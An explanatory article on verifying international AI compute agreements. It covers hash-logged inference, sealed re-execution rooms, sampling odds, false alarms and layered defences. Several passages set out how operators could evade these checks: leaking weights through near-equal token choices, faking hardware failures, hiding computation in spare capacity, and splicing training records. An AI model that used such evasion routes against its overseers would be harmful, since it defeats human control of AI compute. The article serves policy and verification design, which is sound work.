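In the Oxford paper's example, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. A model answers one prompt with 120 tokens and another with 70, so the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator records this in a manifest that lists what each hash contains.

Months later, the verifier asks about that first hash. In Cankaya's system, the check happens in a sealed room inside the operator's data centre, so that no confidential data leaves the site. The room holds at least three sets of computers, supplied separately by the operator, the verifier and a third party. Their only connections to the outside are a few guarded fibres.

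The operator sends in the packets, both prompts, the model's weights and the settings it used. Each set of computers hashes the packets and compares the result with the verifier's copy. If the hashes match, it runs the model on the two prompts to see whether the model produces the recorded answers. It then checks the content against the agreed rules, such as whether the model is on an approved list. Only a short verdict leaves the room, and only if all the computers agree on it.

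The check can fail in three ways:

- If the operator cannot produce data that matches the hash, it has failed outright.
- If the re-run gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the model or settings, or something may have malfunctioned.
- If the computers disagree among themselves, no verdict leaves the room and an investigation begins.

A verifier could abuse the third case, because a deliberate disagreement sends one bit of information outside. Cankaya suggests agreeing in advance on how many such faults to tolerate.

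Re-running a large model quickly takes AI chips, which the verifier may not trust. Cankaya pairs each chip with a small, simple computer that the verifier does trust. This computer passes on the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed answer, so a rigged chip cannot just return it. However, the operator supplies the inputs, and Baker and colleagues warn that malicious code or data could contain precomputed results. A rigged chip might find the answer there, so the inputs need checking as well.

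### Making the re-run match

Two honest runs of the same model can give different answers. Some of the randomness is intentional, because a model usually picks each token by a weighted draw. The operator can record the random seed so that the verifier can reuse it.

Rounding is harder to deal with. Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic,

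$$(10^8+1)-10^8=0,\qquad (10^8-10^8)+1=1,$$

because 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on its software and on how many requests it processes together. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can decide which one the model picks.

A verifier can handle this by accepting small mismatches. The Oxford paper cites one such method and estimates that it leaves a cheater about 0.1 bits of freedom per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second through its answers.

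The other way is to reproduce the rounding exactly. According to Cankaya, the operator has to record the chip model, the exact weights, how the model was split between chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reproduction in software for a small model, and DeepSeek has released inference code whose results do not depend on the batch. Baker and colleagues suggest using integer arithmetic instead, because integer addition does not have this rounding problem.

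A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*, the LessWrong version of the working paper, objected that one unpredictable component anywhere in the software would break exact reproduction, and that any update might introduce one. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter then conceded the point for inference but not for training.

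### The chance of catching a cheat

A verifier cannot re-run everything, so it chooses hashes at random after the operator has committed to them. If a fraction $p$ of the recorded work breaks the rules, and every check on such work exposes it, the chance that $n$ checks find at least one violation is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose a data centre sends 10 million answers a day and secretly uses a forbidden model for 1 per cent of them. With 300 random checks, the chance of missing all 100,000 violations is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent. The size of the data centre doesn't matter, because the formula depends only on the fraction of violations and the number of checks. If the operator cheats on 0.1 per cent of answers, 300 checks a day have a 26 per cent chance of catching at least one violation in a day and an 88 per cent chance over a week.

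*If you can't trust, then verify*, a plain-language account of Cankaya's system, gives the rule of thumb that after $n$ checks without a failure, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that less than $3/n$ of the traffic breaks the rules. After ten thousand clean checks, the limit is 0.03 per cent.

Sampling also makes slow methods practical. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that emulating an AI chip in software takes around 10,000 times as much compute as the original computation. Cankaya assumes that a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles 17 billion requests a day. Emulating 300 of those requests would take as much compute as 3 million ordinary ones, about 0.02 per cent of the total, or more if each check has to re-run a whole batch.

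The formula assumes that checking a violation always detects it. This is reasonable when the operator used the wrong model, because the re-run output will not match the recorded output. It is less reasonable when an approved model did something forbidden, such as helping to write malware, because the outputs will match and detection depends on software that reads the content. If that software recognises half of the violations, 300 checks catch the operator in the example 78 per cent of the time instead of 95 per cent.

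### Innocent mismatches

Cankaya argues that a single failed check is much more dangerous for a treaty member than for an ordinary hacker, because the member wants to stay in the treaty and keep its cheating secret. But a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause was cheating or an innocent fault. The agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every fault as cheating, but members can cheat safely if it accepts every excuse.

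Commenters on the LessWrong version pressed this point, arguing that a cheater could keep its violations below the usual rate of false alarms and let the verifier get used to dismissing them. Suppose 1 in 1,000 honest checks fails for innocent reasons. With 10,000 checks a day, an honest operator would have about 10 failures a day, and one that cheats on 0.1 per cent of its work would have about 20. The verifier could see the difference in the daily total but could not prove cheating from any single failure. With 300 checks a day, the verifier would need weeks to notice the difference.

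The answer depends on how often checks fail on honest work, which nobody has measured for a whole system. Random memory errors are unlikely to explain a failed check. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 errors per billion device-hours, or about one a week across 200,000 devices, and such an error is very unlikely to fall in a random sample. AI chips can fail in other ways, though, and software that judges content is likely to cause far more false alarms. The third-party computers could help settle disputes, and *If you can't trust, then verify* also suggests sending human inspectors.

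### Hidden work that stays inside

The Oxford paper acknowledges that its gateway does not directly prevent hidden computation; it is meant to stop the results from getting out. For two decades, American inspectors similarly stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile. They didn't need to know what happened inside because a missile has to leave the factory to be useful, but an AI model can be useful without leaving the data centre.

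The results smuggled out may also be small. The table compares how long it would take to smuggle out a full 1-terabyte model and a 100-megabyte LoRA update, which is large enough to hold 50 million numbers. The times are the file sizes divided by the rates given in the Oxford paper and Cankaya's system overview.

| Route out of a 200,000-GPU cluster | Rate | LoRA update | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
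| Choosing between near-equal tokens in every answer | 40 megabits a second | 20 seconds | 2.3 days |
| Radio, power lines and similar routes, after countermeasures | 1 kilobit a second | 9 days | 250 years |
| Faking hardware failures to cut answers short | 1.2 kilobits a day | 1,800 years | 18 million years |

The first row assumes full use of the cluster and complete control over its answers. Exact re-execution would close most of that route. The second row is a target that Cankaya considers realistic, not a measurement. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes reaching it with enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections, at an estimated cost below 1 per cent of the cluster's. Even if the target were met, someone could smuggle out a LoRA update in just over a week, and the answer to a research question might take only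 seconds. The gateway also does not restrict messages into the data centre, so the operator can send instructions to a hidden job inside an ordinary-looking prompt.

The Oxford researchers expect that enough successful re-runs would also rule out hidden work, because the cluster would have had no time left for it. This holds only if the declared work uses the chips' full capacity. A service with little traffic at night has spare capacity, and re-running its declared work would not show how that capacity was used. The operator could also exaggerate the declared work. Baker and colleagues describe operators who claim to have run the same job twice, or who add calculations to the code that the chips never carried out. They propose checks for duplicates and unused code, but consider unused code the hardest to detect.

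The verifier therefore needs a separate estimate of how much work the chips did. Re-execution tightens the limit that a power meter puts on that amount, but only if the verifier knows the clock speed. Cankaya's system can also include a timed memory check like the one Monfared and colleagues tested. Fetching the data from another server should add 1 to 2 microseconds, compared with 0.2 or less for a local read. Nobody has shown that a network probe can distinguish the two.

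### Training and several sites

Recording a data centre's external link works best for inference, where each answer leaves the data centre. In training, chips exchange gradients with each other and may send nothing out for days. *If you can't trust, then verify* notes that a check might require re-running the training job from its last checkpoint on the entire data centre.

Baker and colleagues propose re-running random segments between checkpoints instead. This creates new ways to cheat. An operator could join records from different runs, and the mismatch would show up only at the joins, so a random sample would usually miss it. The operator could also submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with values prepared in advance. The main defences are to make the starting weights and the order of the training data verifiably random, so that the operator cannot prepare them, and to run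 tests that need little compute on every segment. A fixed random order is impossible when the model generates its own training data as it learns, as in much reinforcement learning.

Training across several sites is also harder to verify because each site exports updates that an unmonitored cluster could receive. One commenter suggested that every hash leaving one site should match a hash entering another. Cankaya replied that the volume of traffic and the links between sites would make this hard, and proposed sampling the links at unpredictable times. He expects larger clusters to remove the need for multi-site pretraining, which may be optimistic because developers are working on training methods that exchange less data. *If you can't trust, then verify* speculates that those methods could help the verifier by letting it re-run the work of one group of chips without the others.

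Cankaya would start with inference checks and rely on audits of finished models until training checks are ready. An agreement to pause training would need verification before then, so it would have to use recorders inside the cluster or passive signatures.

### Six layers and what each one trusts

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declarations of work are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, that declared clusters do nothing else, and that no undeclared clusters exist. A cheater will target whichever task the verifier does worst. If the verifier has a 99 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre, a careful cheater will build a secret data centre rather than make a false declaration.

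Their scheme has six layers, each of which would cover all four tasks if fully developed.

| Layer | Works if the operator controls the AI chips? | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | No | The chips, their makers and their keys |
| Taps on network traffic | Yes | The taps, the computers that analyse the data, and the guards on the site |
| Power meters and other sensors | Yes | The sensors, the computers that re-run the work, and the guards on the site |
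| Whistleblower programmes | Yes | That staff can report safely |
| Interviews with staff | Yes | That a large group cannot lie consistently |
| National intelligence | Yes | Its own sources |

Layers help most when they fail independently. Two independent layers that each have a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation have a 51 per cent chance together. If a bribed guard can disable both, the second adds little against that attack. Taps and sensors can both be disabled this way, and both need trusted computers for the analysis.

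The Oxford gateway also falls short of a full layer in this scheme. Baker and colleagues want taps that capture the traffic between individual chips, which would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the cluster. They expect taps further from the chips to serve mainly as a supplement to re-execution. However, operators could add the gateway to existing data centres.

The Oxford gateway and Cankaya's system, like flexHEG, cannot reveal undeclared data centres. A commenter told Cankaya that his system still needs mutually trusted chip tracking, and he agreed that the problem was important but left it out of scope. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, using inspections, cameras and hard-to-fake serial numbers. The tracking would not cover chips sold before it began.

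The three layers that depend on people could help to fill it, and they need no new technology. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models lists 529 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, and these counts leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small, carefully watched group, and Baker and colleagues expect that AI systems able to do the engineering would make such a group even smaller.
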